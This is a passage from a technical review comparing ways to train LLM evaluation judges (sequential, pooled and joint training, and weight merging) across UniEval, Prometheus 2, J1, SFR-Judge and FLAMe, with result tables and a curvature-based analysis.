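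The second experiment used Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations in which replies should draw on supplied facts. Its criteria are naturalness, coherence with the conversation, engagingness, and groundedness (whether the reply uses the facts). For naturalness, the bad examples again contain damaged runs of words. For coherence, they are replies from other conversations, and for engagingness, they are dull replies by a small model that was given only one sentence. The groundedness examples are made from facts instead of real replies. The good ones paraphrase a sentence from the supplied facts, and the bad ones come from unrelated facts. The sequential judge learned coherence, naturalness, groundedness and engagingness, in that order.

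| Training | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.547 | 0.607 | 0.596 | 0.511 | 0.565 |
| Pooled | 0.512 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| Sequential with replay | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |

Here the sequential judge has a higher average than the specialists, but only because of groundedness. On the other three criteria, it averages 0.577 and the specialists average 0.583. The advantage also disappears under Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, with the specialists averaging 0.537 and the sequential judge 0.533. Zhong and colleagues give one figure per setting, without error ranges, so the safest reading is that sequential training did about as well as separate training and somewhat better than pooling.

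In HEAP, pooling mainly helped where the specialists were weak. Each UniEval specialist had 30,000 examples and extra preparation, so adding data from other criteria probably helped less. Research on general language tasks supports this explanation. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed data from other tasks into training on a target task. This helped most when the target had very few labels, and the benefit shrank as labels were added. When the target had so many labels that more would not have helped, mixing hurt performance on average across five classification tasks.

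### Testing specialists on other criteria

Zhong and colleagues also tested each summary specialist on the three criteria it had not learned:

| Trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

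On coherence, the relevance judge scored 0.543, almost the same as the coherence specialist, while the consistency judge scored 0.176. The way the examples were made probably explains much of this difference. Bad examples for both relevance and coherence contain sentences from other texts. The faults in bad consistency examples lie within a sentence, and the consistency judge scores sentences one at a time, so it cannot detect that two of them don't belong together.

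Transfer between two criteria also depends on which one the judge was trained on. The coherence judge reached 0.337 on consistency, or 71% of the specialist's correlation, but the consistency judge reached only 32% of the specialist's correlation on coherence. In the dialogue experiment, the engagingness judge scored 0.431 on groundedness, and the groundedness judge scored 0.318 on engagingness. The groundedness judge did worst on coherence, at 0.117, which is unsurprising for a judge trained on isolated facts.

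A criterion that transfers well to another may still not help it when the training data are pooled. Training on relevance alone gave 0.543 on coherence, close to the 0.546 from training on coherence alone. The pooled judge was trained on both sets of examples but scored 0.495 on coherence, the largest loss among the four criteria. The consistency data may well have caused this loss, but Zhong and colleagues did not train judges on pairs of criteria, which would have tested this.

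Judges of reasoning show a similar pattern. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), learning to judge whether a step is valid transfers well to judging whether it is coherent, and vice versa. Judges trained on utility (how much a step helps to reach the right answer) often fail to recognize invalid steps, but considering validity and utility together can improve results.

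### Preliminary training on related tasks

Before training on the evaluation criteria, Zhong and colleagues trained T5 for two passes on 185,523 yes-or-no examples from existing datasets and news articles. They fall into four groups:

- **Inference (85,801 examples):** whether one text follows from another or means the same.
- **Opening sentences (60,000):** whether a sentence is the real first sentence of a news article.
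- **Linguistic acceptability (9,594):** whether a sentence is grammatical English.
- **Question answering (30,128):** yes-or-no questions, most of them about a passage.

Without preliminary training, the sequential judge's average fell from 0.474 to 0.422 on SummEval and from 0.577 to 0.513 on Topical-Chat. The 0.052 drop on SummEval is larger than the 0.031 gained there by switching from pooled to sequential training. The largest drops were in the coherence of summaries, from 0.575 to 0.477, and the groundedness of replies, from 0.575 to 0.440.

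To find out which tasks mattered, Zhong and colleagues left out one group at a time and retrained the summary specialists. The correlations changed as follows:

| Group left out | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | −0.014 | −0.055 | +0.003 | −0.011 |
| Opening sentences | −0.048 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.013 |
| Linguistic acceptability | +0.002 | −0.006 | −0.018 | −0.005 |
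| Question answering | −0.018 | −0.034 | −0.012 | −0.027 |

Most of the larger effects are where one would expect. Inference, which requires checking one text against another, mattered most for consistency. Acceptability judgments mattered most for fluency, even though they make up only 5% of the data. Question answering helped all four criteria, perhaps because it teaches the model to attend to the question, as Zhong and colleagues suggest. Leaving out a group also shortens the training, but that alone wouldn't do the most harm to the criterion that needs the missing skill.

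### An unseen criterion and an unseen kind of text

UniEval can score a criterion it never trained on if it is given a new question. Zhong and colleagues asked the dialogue judge whether Topical-Chat replies were understandable, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with the human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier dialogue metric in their comparison.

This result did not hold when Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *X-Eval*, tested UniEval on FED, another set of rated dialogues. For understandability, the correlation between UniEval's scores and the ratings was 0.082 on single replies and −0.024 on whole conversations. UniEval had trained on Topical-Chat conversations, so the earlier test changed only the criterion, while FED also changed the source of the texts.

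Zhong and colleagues tested the summary judge on a kind of text it had not been trained on, sentences about restaurants and hotels that other systems had generated from structured data. Its average correlation was 0.282. The model with only the preliminary training reached 0.255, so learning to judge summaries added just 0.027. The whole gain was on informativeness, where the correlation rose from 0.180 to 0.225 for restaurants and from 0.181 to 0.249 for hotels. The correlation on naturalness fell slightly for restaurants and rose slightly for hotels.

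### Whether the order explains the gain

Zhong and colleagues suggest that sequential training works because the judge can learn basic features of language before criteria that require more understanding. Their experiments do not test this explanation. They report only one order for each kind of text, and both orders begin with coherence, which requires the judge to relate several sentences or turns to each other. Fluency and naturalness, the most basic criteria, come second.

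The sequential judge also differed from the pooled one in how much it trained on each criterion. Zhong and colleagues trained it for 0.2 to 2 passes per criterion, or 6,000 to 60,000 examples, depending on difficulty. The pooled judge made one to three passes over equal amounts of data for all criteria. The pooled judge may therefore have done worse because of its mixing proportions, which made a large difference in the French and Romanian translation experiment.

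Replay changes the proportions further. If every stage lasted one pass, the judge would process 48,000 coherence examples and 30,000 relevance examples, and repeated data would make up 37.5% of the last stage. On SummEval, the gains over pooling shrink in the order of the stages: 0.080 for coherence, 0.030 for fluency, 0.011 for consistency and 0.002 for relevance. Extra training on the early criteria would produce this pattern. But on Topical-Chat the gains were almost zero for the two earliest criteria, 0.119 for groundedness and 0.042 for engagingness, so extra training does not fully explain the gains.

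Meng and colleagues found that replaying examples from similar earlier tasks also helped a model learn a new task that had few labels. Replaying all earlier tasks equally, as UniEval does, gave less than half of that benefit. Replay could thus account for some or all of UniEval's gain. Zhong and colleagues did not train the judges needed to settle this: a sequential judge without replay, another with a different task order, and a pooled judge with the same data proportions.

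Google's MetricX judges, which score translations, provide some of the missing comparisons. They learn from two kinds of ratings. Overall scores, mostly from non-experts, cover nearly 50 language pairs. Error scores, which count the mistakes that professional translators marked, exist for only a few pairs. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on overall scores and then on error scores. Its pairwise accuracy on English–Czech, a pair with no error scores in the training data, fell from 59.54% to 57.43% in the second stage. When they replayed one overall score for every four error scores, accuracy was 60.16%, so replay fully prevented the forgetting in this case.

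In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) then compared five ways of training a newer judge based on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. The table shows the judge's agreement with human ratings in percent. The error-score column averages three language pairs, and the last column is for ranking whole translation systems rather than single translations.

| Training | Error scores | Overall scores | Overall scores, ranking systems |
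|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores only | 57.80 | 54.72 | 87.65 |
| Error scores only | 59.96 | 54.20 | 86.45 |
| Pooled | 59.93 | 54.91 | 87.80 |
| Overall scores, then error scores | 60.80 | 55.00 | 85.74 |
| Overall scores, then both | 61.05 | 55.14 | 87.08 |

On error scores, training in two stages without replay beat pooling by 0.87 points, and replay added another 0.25. Most of the gain on single translations therefore came from training in two stages. Replay mattered more for ranking systems by overall score, where two-stage training without it lost about 2 points and adding it recovered 1.3 of them.

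These differences are small, and each comes from a single run. Juraska and colleagues also selected the best version of each judge using the same data on which they report results. Two-stage training included an additional round of training, which may explain part of its advantage. They trained on plentiful, rough ratings before scarce, careful ones and never tested the reverse order. The result supports finishing with the best labels, but it is little evidence about whether to begin with simple criteria.

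Recent experiments that do vary the order use reasoning problems. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) compares joint reinforcement learning on three families of puzzles with training on one family at a time, in two different orders. The order noticeably changed the results, and accuracy on earlier families fell as training moved to later ones. Under both orders, the weakest task ended up worse than with joint training. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for training on easy deductive problems before hard ones over training in random order with the same budget. Both results are evidence against a general benefit from learning simple tasks first, although judging text may differ from solving puzzles.

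Some newer judges still learn in stages. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge that first learns to apply a written rubric, then to resist biases, and then to give consistent verdicts across pointwise and pairwise judging. Each stage teaches a general judging skill, so the design isn't evidence about the order in which to teach criteria such as fluency and relevance.

### Later judges of several criteria

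Liu and colleagues built X-Eval, a judge that uses a text's rating on one criterion as evidence about another. Its base model, Flan-T5-large, has 780 million parameters and had already been trained on tasks such as inference. They trained it on 55,602 examples, derived mostly from human ratings, in four formats: giving a score, comparing two texts, ranking three, and answering yes or no. In a second stage, they added the true ratings on the other criteria to the input, written as sentences such as "This sentence is consistent with the source."

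Such ratings aren't available for a new text, so X-Eval has to predict them. It picks the criterion whose definition is most similar to the target's, judges the text on that criterion, and adds the verdict to the input before judging the target. On Topical-Chat, Liu and colleagues varied what the trained judge received about this auxiliary criterion:

| Auxiliary information | Mean Spearman correlation |
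|---|---|
| None | 0.600 |
| The judge's own prediction | 0.605 |
| Human ratings | 0.664 |
| Random ratings | 0.564 |

Human ratings on a related criterion clearly help, but the judge's own predictions provided less than a tenth of that benefit. The second training stage was more useful for unfamiliar criteria. Together with the auxiliary predictions, it raised the average correlation from 0.342 to 0.398 on single replies in FED, whose criteria were all new to the judge. On SummEval, whose criteria were familiar, the average rose only from 0.476 to 0.480.

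Liu and colleagues list UniEval at 0.443 on SummEval and 0.535 on Topical-Chat, the figures for its pooled version. X-Eval scores well above these, at 0.480 and 0.605, but it leads UniEval's sequential version by only 0.006 and 0.028. Liu and colleagues trained no single-criterion specialists, so their results don't show whether learning many criteria together helped or hurt performance on any one of them.

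*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) warns that if a judge's score on one criterion depends on the text's quality on others, the separate scores may become a single overall score in effect. X-Eval could make this error because it uses its verdicts on other criteria when it scores one. For example, it could score a boring reply too high for engagingness because the reply is natural.

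Essay scoring offers a closer comparison with specialists. Do, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*, trained one model to write an essay's scores for up to eleven criteria in sequence, so that each score could depend on the earlier ones. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. The single model averaged 0.695 and eleven specialists averaged 0.683. When the model wrote the scores in reverse order, with the overall score first, it averaged 0.686, so most of its advantage depended on leaving the general criteria until last. This result is about the order in which the model writes scores, not the order of training, because it trained on all the criteria at once.

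The difference is even smaller for a newer essay judge. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared writing all scores together with writing one score at a time, using reinforcement learning in both cases. The averages were 0.734 and 0.731, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) reports on another kind of pooling, which trains one judge to grade essays from eight writing assignments. On one of the five standard divisions of the data, average agreement was 0.003 to 0.005 lower than with a separate judge for each assignment, for each of three types of judge. Pooling reduced the number of training runs in a full evaluation from 40 to 5.

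## Scoring one text and comparing two: joint training against weight merging

Pooling can combine formats as well as criteria. A developer may want one judge that can both score a single answer and choose the better of two. Both formats draw on similar knowledge, but a pointwise judge also needs a fixed standard, because it must decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 without seeing another one. A pairwise judge only has to pick the better answer, which it can do even if it would score both too high.

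A developer can build such a judge by training one model jointly on examples of both formats or by merging the weights of two models, each trained on one format. The two most direct comparisons of these methods reached opposite conclusions.

### Two datasets from the same answers

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) argued for merging in *Prometheus 2*, and several later developers followed them. Their pointwise dataset has 100,000 examples, made up of 20,000 instructions with five answers each, one for every score from 1 to 5. To make the pairwise dataset, they paired the five answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labelled the higher-scored answer the winner. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback comparing the two answers in each of the 200,000 pairs. The two datasets therefore share their instructions, answers and 1,000 criteria, and every pairwise label follows from two pointwise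 scores.

Kim and colleagues used two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Each specialist made one pass over its own dataset, and the joint judge made one pass over both, so merging and joint training used the same examples the same number of times. The simplest merge is

θ_merged = α θ_point + (1 − α) θ_pair

where θ_point and θ_pair are the parameters of the two specialists. With α = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.2 in one specialist and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. For their final judges, Kim and colleagues used a variant called DARE-linear. It randomly discards some of the changes that training made to each specialist, scales up the rest to compensate, and then averages. Developers can merge judges of different languages in the same way, or distill several specialists into one judge by training it on their outputs, but here the specialists differ only in format.

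### Joint training harmed one format and merging helped both

The pointwise results below are Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores, averaged over three test sets. The pairwise results are percentages of agreement with human choices, averaged over three other test sets.

| Training | 7B, pointwise | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, pointwise | 8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.06 | 0.541 | 74.56 |
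| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.82 | 0.625 | 64.40 |
| Pairwise only | – | 72.61 | – | 75.36 |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.06 | 0.595 | 75.29 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.50 | 0.670 | 79.15 |

Joint training lowered the pointwise correlation for both base models but left pairwise accuracy about level with the pairwise specialist's, so the negative transfer was mainly from comparing pairs to scoring single texts. Most of it came from MT Bench, a test set of 320 chatbot answers to 80 prompts, where the correlation fell from 0.561 to 0.450 for the smaller model and from 0.664 to 0.560 for the larger one. On the other two test sets, the larger joint judge was slightly better than the pointwise specialist. Both models judged the same 320 MT Bench answers, so the second model's drop is weaker confirmation than a drop on a second test set would be.

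The mixing proportions may also have favored the pairwise format. Pairs made up two thirds of the joint training data, and Kim and colleagues report only this mixture, although they tried several merging weights and methods. A joint judge trained on equal numbers of pointwise and pairwise examples might have lost less pointwise accuracy.

Training on single scores alone cut the bigger model's pairwise accuracy from 74.56% before training to 64.40%. Joint training prevented this loss.

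Merging had the best average in all four columns, but its advantage varied. In the pairwise format, the smaller merged judge led the joint one by only 0.44 points on average and trailed it by more than five points on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 comparisons about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The larger merged judge was ahead on all three pairwise test sets. In the pointwise format, merging improved on the specialists on two of the three test sets but not on MT Bench, where the merged judges scored 0.548 and 0.665, compared with 0.561 and 0.664 for the specialists.

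One of the merged results seems to be an error. For the test set FLASK, Kim and colleagues give the smaller merged judge a correlation of 0.617 in their main results and 0.659 in their comparison of training methods. The larger judge's correlation is also 0.659, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row. Using 0.617 lowers the smaller judge's average from 0.624 to about 0.610, still well above the specialist's 0.539. The untrained models' FLASK correlations also differ between the two sets of results, so the whole column is somewhat doubtful. Without FLASK, the smaller model's averages are 0.607 for merging, 0.549 for the specialist and 0.499 for joint training, and the three methods rank in the same order for the larger model.

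### Where merging's advantage could come from

Averaging several models can cancel out some of their random errors, whatever they trained on. To test whether this explained the gains, Kim and colleagues merged pairs of 7B judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. Merging two pointwise judges lowered the correlation from 0.539 for a single judge to 0.517, and merging two pairwise judges lowered accuracy from 72.61% to 72.21%. The benefit therefore seems to require different formats. But two judges trained on the same examples also share any errors those examples cause, so this test mainly rules out a benefit from averaging over seeds.

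Pointwise performance was highest when both specialists contributed equally to the merged model (α = 0.5), and pairwise performance was highest when the pairwise specialist contributed 70% (α = 0.3). Kim and colleagues conclude that pairwise training helps pointwise judging more than pointwise training helps pairwise judging. In joint training, the pairwise data also mainly affected pointwise judging, but made it worse.

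Part of the pointwise gain may arise because the same version of GPT-4 wrote the comparisons in the pairwise dataset and supplied the scores in the pointwise tests. A judge that has learned to imitate those comparisons could agree more closely with GPT-4 without agreeing more closely with people. That would help explain why merging beat the pointwise specialist, but not why it beat joint training, which used the same comparisons.

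Kim and colleagues also used the test sets to choose their merging method. They tried six and chose the one with the highest overall average. This probably made little difference, since plain averaging did almost as well. In a comparison that included two extra test sets, plain averaging had a pointwise correlation of 0.652 and a pairwise accuracy of 78.06%, against 0.660 and 78.44% for the chosen method. Two of the other methods did clearly worse in the pointwise format, with correlations of 0.582 and 0.614.

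The paper offers only a tentative explanation for its main result, which is that scoring one text and comparing two are similar enough for weight merging to work without damage, yet different enough for joint training to do worse.

### Building pairs from single items

Zangooei and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026 with a method they call Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation. Their judges only ever score single answers once deployed, and the pairs are there to improve this scoring. The method starts from a pointwise item, which consists of a query, an answer and a yes-or-no label for one criterion. It then has four steps:

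1. One language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a new answer to the same query that should have the opposite label.
2. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the old and new answers twice, once in each order.
3. If both verdicts match the original label, the pair is accepted. Otherwise the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The judge trains on the pointwise items and on the accepted pairs in both orders.

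In one example, the query is "How do I pickpocket a stranger?" The original answer gives instructions and is labeled unsafe. The new answer refuses and offers advice on protecting belongings instead. In the pairwise example, the judge must choose which of the two answers is safe.

The method is meant to keep a judge from learning the wrong distinction, since ordinary pointwise examples differ in many ways. A safe answer about cooking and an unsafe one about theft also differ in topic, length and tone, so a judge could learn to separate them by those features instead of by safety. Two answers to the same query should differ mainly in what decides the label.

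Zangooei and colleagues trained small add-on sets of parameters, called LoRA adapters, for Qwen3-8B. Every criterion had its own adapters, so this experiment pools formats but not criteria. The pointwise datasets were small, with 792 to 1,400 training examples per criterion, and the pairs roughly doubled them. These are the macro-F1 results for judging single answers, with the best of three merging weights for each criterion:

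| Criterion | Pointwise only | Pairwise only | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No hallucination | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Correct tool parameters | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

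Joint training was best on all six criteria. Merging beat the pointwise specialist on two criteria and was worse on four. The pairwise specialists were barely better at scoring single answers than the untrained model, which averaged 74.5. This makes sense, because a judge trained to pick the safer of two answers hasn't been trained to decide whether either one is safe.

### How much of the gain comes from the pairs

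The joint judge had three advantages over the pointwise specialist: the pairwise format, new answers written by a much larger model, and about twice as many training steps. The new answers could also have been used as pointwise examples, each with the opposite label to the original answer. No judge was trained that way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pairwise format itself contributed. The comparison with the merged judge is better controlled, because the pairwise specialist that went into the merge also trained on the new answers.

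Another problem with the correctness result is that the training pairs may contain near copies of test answers. The items come from TruthfulQA, where each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and the random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If the correct answer is in the training set, the method generates an incorrect answer to the same question, which may closely resemble the one in the test set. Zangooei and colleagues kept test answers out of the training pairs, but this does not exclude near copies.

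Each judge also had only one training run. The reported spread, around one point for most results, comes from running the same trained judge ten times. It doesn't include the variation between training runs, which could be larger with so few examples. All the judges for a criterion shared the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The gains of about 1 point on harmful content and tool parameters are therefore uncertain. The gains of 4.7 points on hallucination and 3.2 on how human a text reads are more convincing.

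### Why joint training and merging end up in different places

Zangooei and colleagues also offer a theory of when each method works better. Its central result is about curvature, or how sharply a loss rises as parameters move away from their best values.

Take a single direction in parameter space and let x be the judge's position along it. Near its minimum, a loss is roughly a parabola, ½h(x − m)², where m is the position with the lowest loss and h is the curvature. If the pointwise loss has weight w, joint training minimizes

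½ w h_point (x − m_point)² + ½ (1 − w) h_pair (x − m_pair)²

At the minimum the derivative is zero:

w h_point (x − m_point) + (1 − w) h_pair (x − m_pair) = 0

Solving for x gives

x_joint = [w h_point m_point + (1 − w) h_pair m_pair] / [w h_point + (1 − w) h_pair]

Joint training thus lands at an average of the two best positions, weighted by curvature as well as by w. Merging ignores the curvature:

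x_merged = α m_point + (1 − α) m_pair

A full model has many directions, so in the general formula the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces each h, and a matrix inverse replaces the division. If the two formats have the same curvature in every direction, the curvatures cancel and joint training gives the same result as merging with α = w. If the curvatures differ, joint training can stay near the pointwise optimum in one direction and move to the pairwise optimum in another, while merging moves the same fraction of the way in every direction.

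An example with two directions and equal weights shows how large the difference can be:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise curvature | 10 | 0.1 |
| Pairwise curvature | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pointwise optimum | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise optimum | 1 | 1 |
| Result of joint training | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Result of merging | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Excess pointwise loss is the pointwise loss minus its minimum. For joint training it is ½ × (10 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99²), or about 0.05. For merging it is ½ × (10 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.5²), or about 1.26. The example is symmetric, so the excess pairwise losses are the same. Giving the pointwise specialist more weight would reduce the merged judge's pointwise loss but raise its pairwise loss, which reaches 5.05 at α = 1.

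### What the theory assumes and what it leaves open

The formula for joint training is exact only if both losses are quadratic around the base model's parameters and there is enough data to find each optimum precisely. It also leaves out LoRA's limits on how the parameters can change.

With unlimited data, a judge that only scores single answers would gain nothing from also training on pairs. In the example above, pointwise training alone reaches 0 in both directions and has no excess pointwise loss. Pairs can help only because real datasets are small and leave the specialist short of its optimum.

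For merging, Zangooei and colleagues work out the effect of limited data. Suppose each specialist's parameters contain random error of the same size, and the errors of the two specialists have correlation ρ. Merging multiplies the variance of the error by

α² + (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − α)ρ

With equal weights, this halves the variance if the errors are independent and leaves it unchanged if they are identical. But merging also moves the judge toward the pairwise optimum, which raises the pointwise loss. The best compromise is

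α = (1 + κ) / (1 + 2κ)

where κ is larger when the specialists are noisier and smaller when their errors are more alike or their optima are further apart. With κ = 1, the best α is 0.67, and with κ = 0.1 it is 0.92. Unless the errors are identical or there is no noise, some merge has a lower expected pointwise loss than the pointwise specialist.

Average macro-F1 rose from 81.3 at α = 0.25 to 83.4 at 0.5 and 86.6 at 0.75, and the specialist, which corresponds to α = 1, scored 87.9. The best weight could lie between 0.75 and 1, a range Zangooei and colleagues did not test.

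Their claim that joint training on their pairs beats merging at every weight is a conjecture that depends on two properties of the pairs. The pairwise loss should already be near its minimum at the pointwise optimum, so that the pairs don't pull the judge away from it. The loss should also be sharply curved in the directions that determine whether an answer meets the criterion. The first property probably holds, because a judge that labels both answers correctly will also pick the right one from the pair. The second requires the two answers to differ in little except the criterion, but in the pickpocketing pair the refusal is about 50% longer than the original answer and differs in tone and content. A judge could get this pair right by recognizing refusals. Zangooei and colleagues infer a difference in curvature from the gap in accuracy instead of measuring the curvature.

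### Why the two experiments disagree

Kim and colleagues built their pairs from the same answers as their pointwise examples. Zangooei and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they explain Kim and colleagues' result by saying that the two datasets were separate, which would make the specialists' errors less alike and favor merging. A judge that scored every answer correctly would also choose correctly in every pair, so according to the theory, training on the pairs should not have moved the judge far from the pointwise optimum.

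The theory also doesn't show how merging could beat joint training in both formats. Joint training minimizes the weighted sum of the two losses, so within the parabola approximation no merge can have a lower loss in both formats. Zangooei and colleagues calculate that an equal merge of two specialists with independent errors has the same variance as joint training on all the data, so random error doesn't change this conclusion much. Their result on merging is that it can beat pointwise-only training. Merging's success in both formats in *Prometheus 2* must therefore come from something outside the theory, such as imperfect training or the difference between a low loss and a high correlation with GPT-4.

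The experiments differ in several other ways. Kim and colleagues trained one judge on 1,000 criteria with a five-point scale, used pairs of answers that could differ in any respect, and tested the judge on other datasets. Zangooei and colleagues trained a judge for one criterion with a yes-or-no label, used pairs written for the purpose, and tested the judge on items from the same dataset. Any of these differences could matter, and neither group tested them separately.

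### Other judges that learn both formats

A third comparison supports joint training. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 pairs of answers to chat requests and mathematics problems. One answer in each pair was deliberately produced to be worse, for example by answering a distorted version of the request. The pairwise judge sees both answers and earns a reward for choosing the better one. The pointwise judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better one gets the higher score. Both formats therefore use the same labels.

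Whitehouse and colleagues trained a specialist judge for each format and a joint judge for both, all based on Qwen3-32B. They tested the judges on 12,700 pairs of answers to problems with checkable solutions. Accuracy in both orders is the share of pairs that a judge gets right whichever answer comes first. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it is unaffected by the order, but it can give both answers the same score.

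| Judge | Format in the test | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise specialist | Pairwise | 74.6 | 65.2 | 14.5 |
| Joint | Pairwise | 76.8 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| Pointwise specialist | Pointwise | – | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| Joint | Pointwise | – | 70.6 | 10.5 |

The joint judge was more accurate in both formats and gave fewer ties when scoring single answers. Its pairwise verdicts appear to change with answer order more often than the specialist's, but the reported rates of change are inconsistent with the reported accuracies. A verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders, so average accuracy should equal the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the rate of changed verdicts. That implies rates of about 18.4% for the specialist and 19.0% for the joint judge, a much smaller increase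 than reported.

The joint judge compares two answers by scoring each, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues' standard pairwise judge names the winner directly. They found little difference between such variants in smaller judges, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the gain.

Like Kim and colleagues, Whitehouse and colleagues built both formats from the same answers, but joint training helped pointwise judging in *J1* and harmed it in Kim and colleagues' work. One possible reason is that the pointwise judge in *J1* is rewarded for putting two answers in the right order, as the pairwise judge is, so it has no outside scale to learn. Kim and colleagues' pointwise judge had to learn which answers deserve a 3 and which a 4, and pairs contain no information about that. *J1* also used reinforcement learning and a larger base model, which could also explain the difference.

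Results for other joint judges are harder to interpret because there are no matching specialists. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge on rating single answers, comparing two, and answering yes-or-no questions about an answer. Their 680,000 training examples each contain a good and a bad output, and training makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. These are the averages for some of the judges they tested:

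| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation of single ratings | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 80.91 | 0.68 | 85.41 |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 84.25 | 0.76 | 85.60 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B (pairwise only) | 77.49 | – | – |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B (pairwise only) | 80.03 | – | – |
| Themis, 8B (single ratings only) | – | 0.62 | 49.31 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B (merged) | 69.86 | 0.63 | 77.78 |

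The joint judges did better on average than judges that specialize in one format, although the Skywork judges were slightly ahead at both sizes on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons. But the judges also differed in their data and training methods, and the training method had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B judge only to imitate the good outputs, its pairwise accuracy was 73.2% instead of 80.9%. They also tried removing certain kinds of training example, but not a whole format, so their results don't show whether training on each format improved performance on the other.

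Themis learned to rate single answers but got only about half of the yes-or-no questions right, which suggests that skill in one pointwise format does not automatically carry over to another. Some of these errors may come from the unfamiliar type of output rather than from poor judgment.

A judge that learns both formats can still contradict itself by scoring answer A above answer B but choosing B when it sees them together. Kim and colleagues measured how often judges agree with human choices in each format. On one test set, their smaller merged judge agreed 75.07% of the time when it compared two answers and 68.11% when it scored them separately. For Auto-J, an earlier judge trained jointly on both formats, agreement dropped from 76.64% to 47.40%. But GPT-4, which had no special training as a judge, dropped almost as much, from 83.12% to 54.27%. Equal scores count as errors here, so much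 of the drop may reflect ties. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that merging makes a judge more consistent.

*FairJudge* targets this inconsistency more directly. In the last stage of training, the judge evaluates the same answers in both formats and earns a higher reward when the results agree. On a benchmark made by the same process as the training data, the two formats agreed in 65.52% of cases, up from 60.59% for the base model, but still disagreed about a third of the time. The formats can also agree when both verdicts are wrong, although removing this last stage lowered agreement with human choices on a separate test from 76.83% to 74.50%.

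Outside text judging, Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, found that joint training worked much better than merging for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. Joint training achieved 116% to 120% of the gains that four specialists had made on their own skills, while averaging the specialists' weights achieved 52% and a merging method that resolves conflicting changes achieved 64%.

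## Pooling on a large scale: FLAMe and FARE

HEAP pooled 22 evaluation tasks, and UniEval pooled four criteria. Google and Salesforce have since worked on a far larger scale. Google used 5.3 million judgments in 2024, and Salesforce used 2.5 million examples in 2025. Their judges matched or beat much larger prompted models on many tests. But neither company trained specialists on the same labels, so we can learn little from their results about how much the pooled tasks helped or harmed each other.

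### One text format for 102 tasks

*Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Google's judge, FLAMe, trained on 102 tasks. All the judgments come from people. The sources include SummEval and HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot answers that supplies tasks for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. More than half of the examples are pairwise comparisons or pointwise ratings. Most of the rest are written explanations or classifications, such as whether an article supports a summary.

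Every example has the same three blocks of text. The instructions define the task and the criterion, the context contains the texts to judge, and the evaluation is the answer the model learns to write. In one example, an article reports that a London council plans to sell a Henry Moore sculpture, and a summary describes the sculpted woman as "sitting on a concrete plinth". The correct evaluation is "No", with the explanation that the article doesn't mention a plinth. Vu and colleagues spent three to four hours on each dataset. They based their instructions on those given to the original annotators and asked the datasets' creators about anything unclear.

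The base model, PaLM-2-24B, has 24 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions.

### What the size cap does

FLAMe samples tasks in proportion to their size, but counts no task as larger than 2^16, or 65,536, examples. If n_e is the number of examples for task e, the task's share of training is

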